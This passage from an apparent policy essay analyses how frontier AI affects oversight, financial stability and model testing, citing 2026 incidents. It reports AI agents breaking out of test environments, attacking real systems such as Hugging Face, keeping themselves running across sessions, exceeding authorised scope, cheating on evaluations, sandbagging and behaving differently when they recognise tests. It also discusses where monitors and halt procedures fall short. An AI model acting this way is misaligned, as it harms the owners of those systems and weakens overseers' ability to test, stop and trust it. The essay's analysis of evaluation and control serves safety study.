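OpenAI has evidence that better oversight would have helped. When it repeated the ExploitGym evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tested models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its newer monitoring, which checks the model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This second result probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI had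 improved it using what it learned from the incident. Still, the company had monitors in July and was not running them on this test, which is a simpler mistake than being unable to understand the model.

### Why a faster loop could be harder to oversee

Human oversight could fail because companies build models faster than people can review them, even if no model tries to gain power. If a company took 12 months to build its first model, and each model shortened the work on the next by a fifth, the eighth would take about two and a half months. A three-month safety review would fit easily into the first year, but it would take longer than building the eighth model. These numbers are invented, but any steady acceleration would eventually make building a model quicker than a review of fixed length.

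The company can speed up the review by giving it to AI, as Anthropic did with its transcripts, which were so numerous that it had little choice. But the reviewers then come from the same company as the models they review, and may share their weaknesses. If Claude tends to regard a certain shortcut as harmless, a Claude reviewer may not flag it. Recursive self-improvement makes this worse when AI also writes the monitoring software and the training tasks. A mistake in one generation can then help shape the next, while people might see satisfactory reports throughout.

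Models that are better at research also tend to be better at escaping the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI had tested the July environment beforehand and thought it was secure, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Engineers can fix each flaw after an incident, but a more capable model may find others. These undiscovered flaws can be dangerous even if the model has no grand plan. That is true even of a model that recognises when people are testing it, which is a problem for testing in general.

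The speed of the agents is another concern. On 20 September the alert worked and people responded within minutes, yet the run continued for hours. That run only involved asking a chatbot about France, but the same delay would matter much more if an agent were moving through a hospital's network.

### What keeps the loop open

However, building a frontier model involves much more than writing code. A company has to pay for computing power, wait for large training runs to finish, find out whether an idea works at full size and agree on what to do next. AI can speed up some of these steps without speeding up the others. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only five times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which model generations keep arriving faster without limit.

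It is less reassuring about oversight. In the example above, a fivefold increase would cut the 12 months to about two and a half, still too short for a three-month review. A slow step also gives people control only if they use it to decide something. Waiting for a delivery of chips, for example, slows the loop down without adding any oversight.

The better evidence that people remain in charge is that OpenAI halted training twice in three months, kept its largest run on hold and held back a finished model, even though this set its research back considerably. By November it had also changed how it trains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now takes place offline, and the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表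 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic part of this is itself a closed loop, like a thermostat. People set the limit and a machine enforces it, which seems sensible when the agents act faster than the staff.

The company made all of these decisions itself, however. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that human control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But a limit that a developer sets for itself can preserve human oversight while giving no one outside the company a part in it, and competition gives each developer a reason to loosen the limit.

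The record of 2026 supports Bailey's second premise, about society, better than it supports what he said about self-improvement. Nolan (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. Some employees knew for weeks, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. In Australia, OpenAI knew about the June break-ins for almost four weeks before it told any of the agencies. Its engineers could still intervene throughout that time, but the government did not know that the models had entered its systems.

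## How frontier AI could threaten financial stability

None of the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 stopped a bank or a payment system from working. Bailey's third premise is that frontier AI increases the cyber threats facing the financial system, but an attack on one bank threatens financial stability only if the damage spreads to many firms and people lose either services they depend on or their trust in the system. The evidence is strong for the early steps in this process and weaker for the later ones.

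### From a software flaw to a stopped payment

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read private files or take control of a computer. Finding such a flaw could take an expert days or weeks. Frontier models can now find many of them quickly, and this is the best-established part of the argument.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* gives several examples of frontier AI helping to find software flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but in May it announced 26, and frontier models had found most of the underlying problems. A model also found old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, and in FFmpeg, which is heavily tested open-source software.

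In all these cases, defenders were using the models. Attackers can use the same abilities, and the National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that frontier AI already helps them find weaknesses, write code to exploit them and automate parts of an attack. It is harder to know how often attackers use the strongest models, or whether they have used them against banks. Bailey (2026) told MPs in a letter on 9 July that he thought people had so far used these models mainly for defence.

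Attackers have a lasting advantage because they need only one flaw that a bank has overlooked, while the bank has to deal with every serious flaw in its own systems and monitor its suppliers' systems too. After finding a flaw, the bank has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, work out which systems contain it, repair it, test the repair and install it without interrupting the service. If AI speeds up finding and exploiting flaws more than it speeds up these other tasks, attackers will gain. But defenders can inspect their own code and may get a new model first, so nobody can yet say which side will benefit more.

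The next link is shared technology, which the cloud outage of October 2025 already demonstrated without AI. To see why sharing matters so much, suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of an outage on any given day, for unrelated reasons. Three or more of them will be down on the same day about once every 24 years. If all ten instead depend on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing each day, each bank is as reliable as before, but all ten will go down together three or four times a year.

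Besides the largest cloud companies, the FPC was concerned about smaller shared suppliers, including the contractors that manage computer systems for other firms. Widely used software can cause the same problem, and so can telecoms and energy companies. Even an attack that does little damage may disrupt banks, because a supplier that finds an intruder may shut down its service as a precaution. This protects the data but cuts off every bank that relies on the service.

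The idea that an attacker using AI could cause this kind of failure across the financial sector is conjecture. The last step, from several failures to a crisis, is even less certain. Banks rely on payments they receive during the day to make their own, so a bank that cannot send money may leave others short. Customers who can't log in to their accounts can't easily tell whether their bank has a computer problem or has run out of money, so they might move their savings as soon as the app works again.

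The Bank of England thinks a loss of confidence is most likely when nobody can judge the scale of an incident while it is happening. That seems plausible, although people put up with ordinary banking outages fairly often and don't usually start a run. Losing access to several banks for several days while markets were already falling would test confidence much more than losing one bank's app for a few hours. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) pointed out that an attack could coincide with other trouble and make it worse.

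### When the repairs cause the outage

AI could also threaten financial stability even without an attacker. Bailey told MPs that the number of flaws AI discovers could become a source of systemic risk, because firms would have to change their software much faster and more often. Each software repair, or patch, changes a working system and can break something.

The best-known recent case came in July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine but faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The incident was not an attack and had nothing to do with frontier AI.

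An example with invented figures shows how a flood of flaws could cause more outages. A bank learns of 100 flaws a week that it needs to fix, and its staff can fix up to 110. One patch in 200 fails and interrupts a service, causing about one interruption a fortnight. AI then triples the number of flaws the bank learns of to 300 a week. The bank can carry on as before, double its staff, or hurry. If it hurries, it can install all 300 patches, but it tests them less and one in 100 fails, causing about three interruptions a week.

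| Situation (invented figures) | Patches a week | Unfixed flaws after 26 weeks | Failed patches a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flaws a week, before AI | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 300 flaws a week, same staff | 110 | 4,940 | 0.55 |
| 300 flaws a week, twice the staff | 220 | 2,080 | 1.1 |
| 300 flaws a week, all patched in a hurry | 300 | 0 | 3 |

A bank that rushes to fix flaws in its systems keeps attackers out but interrupts its own services six times as often as before. If it keeps working at its usual pace, it has few interruptions but almost 5,000 known flaws after six months. Even with twice the staff, the backlog keeps growing because the bank can't fix flaws as fast as new ones arrive each week.

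The size of the backlog depends greatly on how long the flood of flaws lasts. If it ended after ten weeks and the bank went back to 100 flaws a week, the doubled staff would have a backlog of 800, which they could clear in about seven weeks. If the flood never ended, the backlog would keep growing. This is why the FPC told firms to plan for a higher volume of flaws that might be permanent.

The example is too pessimistic in some ways. It treats all flaws alike, whereas a sensible bank fixes the dangerous ones first and lets many of the others wait. AI can also help write and test patches, so staff could safely handle more of them. And reports of flaws arrive gradually, because people have to check what the models find. By late May, Mythos had found more than 23,000 possible flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers, across 281 projects.

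In another way the example is too optimistic, because it covers only one bank. If ten banks make separate mistakes, their outages will mostly fall on different days, but if a supplier rushes out a faulty patch, all its customers may install it on the same day. Installing the patch at a few banks first would reveal the fault but leave the rest exposed to attackers while they waited. The National Cyber Security Centre has also warned that organisations face greater operational risks if they cannot keep up with faster patching (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

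Testing a model before its release would do little to shorten this backlog of repairs. It could give banks a few weeks' head start on attackers, which is valuable if they use the time well. But Bailey's July proposal to test new models across critical national infrastructure would presumably uncover more flaws, which would add to the repairs banks have to make.

### The FPC's three scenarios

In July the FPC described three scenarios instead of predicting the outcome. It thought this would depend on how much further the models improved, how soon attackers got hold of them and how quickly firms sped up their repairs.

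In the best case, models do not rapidly become better at attacking, attackers do not get them quickly, and defenders adapt in time. The backlog of unfixed flaws stays broadly stable. Even so, firms have to patch constantly, some patches cause outages, and firms spend money on defence that they might have spent on something else. Firms may also come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their security, which would make those companies a new kind of shared supplier.

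In the middle scenario, models improve but still can't reliably attack well-defended targets on their own. Large banks and their main suppliers cope, but smaller firms have more trouble because they often have fewer security staff and less money for faster repairs. Disruption then spreads through a weak shared supplier, or through a sector such as telecoms, even though the large banks have protected their own systems.

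In the worst case, AI improves rapidly, attackers gain access to it quickly and firms adapt slowly. The backlog of unfixed flaws rises sharply, so attackers can exploit the same flaw at several firms at once, or firms have to install inadequately tested emergency patches. Suppliers can't help all their clients at the same time, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement.

These scenarios are indicative, not forecasts. The FPC was most definite about patching, which it expected to be substantially faster and more frequent in every scenario, with more errors as a result. Even the optimistic scenario therefore includes an outage caused by a patch, while a system-wide attack belongs to the pessimistic one.

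### September and November

The FPC met again on 25 September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test attacked real systems. According to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026), it concluded that increasingly autonomous models could take unexpected actions when safeguards were weak, and that this reinforced its July view of frontier AI. The FPC had mostly considered people using models to attack in July, but in September it added the possibility of a model doing something harmful that nobody had asked for.

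The record came out on 30 September, the day of Bailey's article. Ingham quotes the FPC's judgement that the likelihood of interconnected vulnerabilities turning into actual trouble "has risen". As well as AI, this judgement reflected the committee's worries about renewed conflict in the Middle East, government bond yields at levels not seen since 2008 in several countries, and hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to trade British government bonds.

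The FPC had become more concerned by the time the Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* on 26 November 2026. It described cyber and operational risks as "a more prominent threat to financial stability" and highlighted the growing abilities of AI agents and open-weight models. It also referred to the difficulty of controlling groups of agents as well as single ones, a problem OpenAI had discovered through an incident that harmed Hugging Face.

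The November assessment also put more weight on shared technology. In July the main worry about it was that an attack or a bad patch could spread through suppliers that banks already shared. In November the FPC added that AI itself was deepening the connections between firms, because they were coming to rely on the same technologies and providers. The new dependence on AI companies, which was part of the best case, was therefore starting to appear.

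Financial firms seem to agree that the danger is growing. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the hacking abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the following two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The industry was already worried about hackers before Mythos. In a different Bank survey, conducted before the latest frontier models appeared, 82% of respondents put cyber-attacks among their top five risks to the financial system. Because the two surveys used different questions, the figures don't measure a rise.

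The FPC's best case looks less likely at the end of 2026 than it did in July. It depended on models not quickly getting better at carrying out attacks, and on attackers not quickly gaining access to those models. The growth in agents and open-weight models makes both conditions less likely to hold, so the outcome depends largely on how fast banks and their suppliers adapt.

### Do the limits of July still hold?

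In his letter of 9 July, Bailey gave MPs several reasons to think the danger was still limited, though he warned that all of them could be temporary. Models had carried out attacks in test environments, but this did not show that they could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world. They struggled to work reliably, persistently and covertly. They were also expensive to use on a large scale, and only trusted partners had access to the most powerful ones.

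The reassurance about test environments began to weaken within days. AISI's results in the spring had come from simulated networks with nobody defending them, but the company that OpenAI's agents broke into from 11 July was real and had its own defences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The models had been expected to struggle with persistence, but the agents improvised a way to keep working when individual sessions ended.

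The agents were not covert, however, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, relying substantially on its own AI-based defences. A large bank might have done as well or better, and nobody has shown that the same agents could have got into one. The agents also had advantages that an ordinary criminal would lack, including OpenAI's computers and an unreleased model.

Other tests produced similar results on a smaller scale. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. AISI documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models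 hacking during testing* (2026). These cases show that models can get into some real systems, but not whether they can do so reliably against the best-defended ones.

Cost is the limit on attackers that has weakened least, though it was never as strong as it sounds. In a joint statement published by the FCA in May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had already said that the models could outdo a skilled practitioner at lower cost. Running hundreds of copies can still be expensive, even if each is cheaper than an expert, but that probably restrains a small gang more than a hostile state. The price of running a model of a given ability has also been falling for years, and open-weight models can be cheaper to use than the leading commercial ones.

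Restricted access mostly no longer works as a general protection. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. Developers can still withhold their newest models, but once a model is released, the main protection is the safeguards that block harmful requests. Bailey told MPs that these safeguards were not universally reliable. Attackers can also steal a customer's account or trick a model into helping.

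Open-weight models weaken the protection further. In July the FPC cited AISI's evidence that they may lag the best closed models by only four to eight months. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, treated the speed of this spread as the reason for urgency. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, so that lag would bring open-weight models of similar ability between August and December 2026. Open-weight models might become dangerous before they fully catch up. In November the Bank warned that they could make advanced AI "more readily available and useful to malicious actors", as quoted in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

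Bailey's general warning that the limits might not last has therefore proved sound. One of his reasons was that models were already speeding up parts of AI research. The FPC was more cautious about this in July than he was in September, noting that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "remains unproven". The cyber danger does not depend on such self-improvement, because the abilities that worried the FPC had already improved quickly while people were still running the research.

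### AI's effects on markets

The FPC considers hacking the most immediate danger from frontier AI, but AI agents could pose others. They may come to make payments for their owners, which raises questions about fraud and liability. They may also trade in financial markets, where many similar agents could sell at the same time. Evidence up to July suggested that trading firms were using the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work, so the risk from AI trading is still largely in the future.

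The money that investors have put into AI is a more pressing concern. Companies worldwide had issued about $450bn of AI-related debt in 2026 by early September, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026). The November report's narrower estimate, which covered only AI-related bonds from hyperscalers (the technology firms that run the largest data centres), was more than $305bn for the full year. The Bank put these firms' total debts and commitments at over $4 trillion, including money they have promised but do not show as debt on their balance sheets.

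The borrowers expect AI to earn enough to repay their debts. It may, but the day after his article appeared, Bailey told the BBC that every company was "currently priced to be a winner", and that in the past not every company had won. His example was Netscape, an internet company that few people now remember.

If investors lowered their expectations, share prices would fall first. Hedge funds that had bought shares with borrowed money would have to sell, pushing prices down further, and might also sell government bonds to raise cash. Lenders could lose money too, but it would be hard to tell which ones because much of the borrowing goes through separate companies backed by leases and guarantees. The FPC called the financing increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on its chips.

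In November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week. Prices partly recovered and the Bank saw little effect elsewhere, but the FPC thought a more severe fall could spread to government bonds.

Model testing does not address this risk. A test can measure whether a model is good at hacking or whether its safeguards work, but not whether customers will pay enough for it to cover the cost of a data centre. A developer with a safe model could still ruin its lenders if a rival sold something similar for half the price. Testing might prevent an accident that would frighten investors, but it would not reduce the debts. A bad test result could even delay a product and bring forward a fall in share prices, though that would be a poor reason not to run the test.

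The Bank has more conventional tools for losses of this kind, chiefly the capital it makes banks hold. In September the FPC kept one such requirement, the countercyclical capital buffer, at 2%. Banks build up this extra capital in ordinary times, and the FPC can lower the requirement in a crisis so they can absorb losses and keep lending.

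## Testing the models: what it measures and how far it can be trusted

Model testing means examining an AI model, before or after release, for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards. The developer, a government body such as AISI, or an outside organisation such as METR may do it. Bailey wants to start with testing, but a model can do well in one kind of test and badly in another, so it matters which kind he means.

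### Four kinds of test

Capability tests measure how well a model can do a task, such as breaking into a computer network. Testers want to see its best performance, so they tell it exactly what to do, give it good tools and often switch off its safeguards.

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A tester might give an agent a routine office task, leave someone else's password where the agent will find it, and see whether the agent uses it. In September 2026 AISI published a test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a victim through software or suppliers the victim trusts.

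Safeguard tests measure whether a model's refusals and filters hold up against someone determined to get past them. These safeguards often fail. In February AISI announced an automated method of producing "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to help with many kinds of forbidden request. The method worked even against the best-defended systems.

Control tests measure whether people can stop or correct a model, which was Bailey's stated aim. They are the least developed of the four types of test.

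If a developer announces that a model has passed its safety tests, people need to know which tests. A model might be excellent at hacking but never hack anyone unasked and stop as soon as someone tells it to, while a much weaker model might ignore every order to stop.

### What a control test would have to show

Suppose an agent has started copying a hospital's patient records and will finish in 40 minutes. In that time, someone has to notice, someone with authority has to decide to stop the agent, and the order has to work. When an OpenAI agent got out of its offline environment on 20 September, staff noticed soon enough to meet that deadline but took hours to end the run. Testers who checked only the alarm would have rated that system well.

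Stopping the agent also means stopping anything it has started. It may have launched copies of itself, passed work to other agents or collected passwords that will still work after it is shut down. Correcting the agent is even harder, because engineers can train a behaviour out of a model in the situations they thought of and leave it intact in others. They would have to test the correction on cases they had not used to make it.

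The most useful control test would probably be a surprise drill for the staff on duty. Testers would instruct the agent to keep going, since a cooperative agent is easy to stop. They would repeat the drill many times and report the slowest response as well as the average, because one slow response is enough to lose the records. Bailey also wrote about society's ability to intervene, so some drills would have to begin with a request from outside the company.

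Parts of this already exist. AISI's Control Red Team plays the attacker against the monitoring systems that frontier companies run internally, and in July AISI published early lessons and discussed the problems that remain open. That work mainly covers how trouble is detected. OpenAI has a 35-second limit for halting a research job once there is a reason to stop it. A test of the whole sequence would also have to include the people in between, who may be asleep, unsure or reluctant to interrupt an expensive experiment.

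### An AISI evaluation from start to finish

Capability testing is much further along. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test in enough detail to follow each step.

Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI could compare the model with older ones because it had been running cyber tests since 2023. AISI has called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, so a developer could refuse access, which could prevent testing before regulation.

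It then set the model two types of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. These challenges range from beginner to expert level. Each tests a particular skill, but a real attack may take dozens of steps across many computers, so AISI also built "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. In another, "Cooling Tower", the model has to attack the technology that runs industrial equipment.

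AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access. The results are therefore evidence of what it can do when instructed, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would attack anyone on its own initiative.

The testers also limited how much computing the model could use on each attempt. They measured this in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. The limit was 2.5 million tokens for the easier challenges, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for the ranges, which is more than 100 times the length of *War and Peace*. Models don't do equally well every time, so AISI averaged the results of five runs on the challenges and ten on the ranges.

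Scoring a capture-the-flag challenge is simple because the model either gets the flag or doesn't. On a range, AISI counts completed steps as well as complete attacks, so a model that gets through 30 steps scores higher than one that gets through three. Testers also need to read the transcripts to see how a model got its result, and AISI has released software called Transect to help.

AISI published the scores with their limitations and advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. These are ordinary precautions, but they help most on weakly defended systems like those in the test.

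### What AISI found in 2026

Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower.

AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the ranges from beginning to end. Bailey cited this evaluation in his July letter to MPs as evidence that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind. Testing had already helped the Bank by showing within weeks that the danger did not depend on one company's decisions about one model.

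In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, because ten attempts is a small number. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, the newer one would still finish at least three more times than the older one in about one comparison in eight. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

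AISI also estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI said it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

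By July it was testing Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with its American counterpart, CAISI. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

### Scores can be too low or too high

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by watching it succeed, but a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. AISI was careful not to draw that conclusion when Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower. The model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

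The computing limit can also make a score too low. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. In July AISI reported that raising such limits changes how capable models appear, how difficult a task they can solve and how fast the field seems to be progressing. A government with a large budget might therefore get better results from a model than AISI did.

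A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it hid its abilities well, testers would underestimate the risk it posed. AISI published a study in December 2025 that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

Scores can also overstate the real danger. AISI's ranges had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. It planned to build ranges with active monitoring and staff who respond to an attack as it happens.

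AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret. If a model gets the flag by exploiting a mistake in the challenge's setup, its score overstates its skill at the intended task. It may still be worrying that the model looked for the mistake.

Nobody knows how big each of these errors is, so we can't assume they cancel out. Results also depend on the software and instructions around a model, as OpenAI found when it repeated ExploitGym with its public ChatGPT set-up. Testers should try a model both in the form customers will use and in the most dangerous form an attacker could put together. If they test only one, they may be badly wrong about the other.

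### How much a clean test can rule out

A behaviour test may find no failures at all. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials, and the mathematics is simple.

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly find the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, and rule out higher failure rates "at 95% confidence" because they would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

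After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. It may be much lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. If people use the model a million times, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
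| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

(The first row uses the exact formula, since 3/*n* is a poor approximation for only ten trials.)

Running many trials is expensive when the tasks are long. At an invented price of $5 per million tokens, a run that uses 100 million tokens costs $500. Three hundred runs would cost $150,000, which a government can afford, but three million would cost $1.5bn.

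Small tests can miss even common failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what AISI had authorised in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. At that rate, a test of only five runs would have shown no such failures about 31% of the time.

The formula also overstates a model's reliability in practice, because trials are rarely independent. Three hundred runs of the same task are mostly evidence about that task. A model that books flights 300 times without misbehaving may still behave very badly when it has to find a health statistic.

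Testers can, however, learn more from each trial by targeting the conditions in which they suspect a model will fail. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its task is impossible, and one in 1,000 ordinary tasks is impossible. Testers who suspect this can give it 300 impossible tasks. If it behaves well in all of them, its failure rate on impossible tasks is probably below 1%, so impossible tasks should cause no more than about ten failures in a million ordinary uses. Learning as much about this danger from ordinary tasks would have taken 300,000 trials. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that saves effort by stopping tests where the results are already precise enough and continuing them where the results are uncertain.

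Targeted tests are by far the best way to address rare failures, but they work only for causes someone has thought of. Before the summer of 2026, few testers would have thought to check whether a question about skin medicines could lead a model to break into a government website.

### Models that recognise a test

All this arithmetic assumes a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves.

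Models can find out a surprising amount about where they are running. In April 2026 AISI put an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite AISI's first attempts to prevent this. An agent that has identified its surroundings as a testing institute can easily guess that it is being tested, though this doesn't prove that the agent would have behaved differently elsewhere.

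A test could provide much weaker evidence if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of trials. Testers who run 300 trials will see no failures about 55% of the time. When that happens, they will conclude that the failure rate is probably no higher than 1%, although it is 2% in real use.

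In 2026 it was unclear whether newer models had actually improved. AISI and Anthropic both investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real targets in AISI's test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations, among the best informed in the field, disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Customers will benefit too if the reason is training, but may not if it is awareness of the evaluation.

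Anthropic also treats this as an open problem. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common, and that models' hidden abilities are stronger, than the company believes.

Testers can respond by making tests more like real use, for example by basing them on tasks that customers have set. They can also count only the runs in which the model's written reasoning shows no sign of treating the task as a possible test. In the example above, that would leave only 30 of the 300 trials, and even if none of those 30 failed, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. A model can also treat a task as a possible test without its written reasoning showing it.

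Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic's own incidents suggest that a model that thinks nothing is real may be more reckless than usual, so testers can't assume that every model behaves worse in real use than in tests. They need to know whether the model believed the situation was real, which is hard to find out.

### Models used inside the laboratory

Bailey wanted testing before and after deployment, which most people would take to mean public release. Developers' own staff may use a model for months before its release, and some models are never released. On 15 July 2026, the date its August risk report covers, Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which it used only internally.

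Internal use may be more dangerous than outside use. Staff may give a model access to the company's code, its computers and the training of the next model, so any recursive self-improvement would happen there. Anthropic argues in the August report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, is more likely to come from internal use than from outside use. Testing that begins only when a model is ready for customers is too late for this risk.

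Developers can test models before staff start using them, and Anthropic has a review for this purpose. Outsiders have also begun to examine developers' models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted version.

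In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

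Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have removed passages or stopped them from publishing. It did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments. They gave an outside opinion on Anthropic's argument but ran no new tests of its models.

METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would automate AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

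The two reviews together make Anthropic's conclusion believable for July, but less so for later models. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, people will need another reason to trust its successor. The early warning threshold is meant to show when to start looking for one, but METR and Anthropic could not be sure they would agree on whether the models had reached it.

### Open-weight models after testing

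When a developer keeps a model on its own computers, testers can at least expect customers to use much the same model they examined. They can't expect this with an open-weight model, because users can fine-tune it (train it further).

One possible answer is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. In October 2026 AISI examined this for open-weight models that work with proteins. Filtering removed the intended abilities without much damage to others, but the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. AISI studied biological models, so the results for hacking could differ.

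Testers should therefore treat an open-weight model's refusals as temporary. They can fine-tune a copy to remove the refusals, as an attacker might, and then measure what the altered model can do. If it can do too much harm, the developer has to act before release. A control test is almost pointless after release, since nobody can stop every copy.

Open-weight models are easier to test in one respect, because once they are published, anybody with enough computing power can examine them without asking permission. AISI uses such tests to measure how far these models lag behind closed ones. In July it put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months for two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

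### Testing after release

Real use provides far more trials than any laboratory can run. It also reduces uncertainty about evaluation awareness, since at least some of the situations are real. Developers can search records of their models' actions for failures, within the limits set by customer privacy.

Such searches can find very rare events. When Anthropic first looked for break-ins by Claude during cyber tests, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in every 47,000. By the earlier arithmetic, testers would need roughly 141,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that rare.

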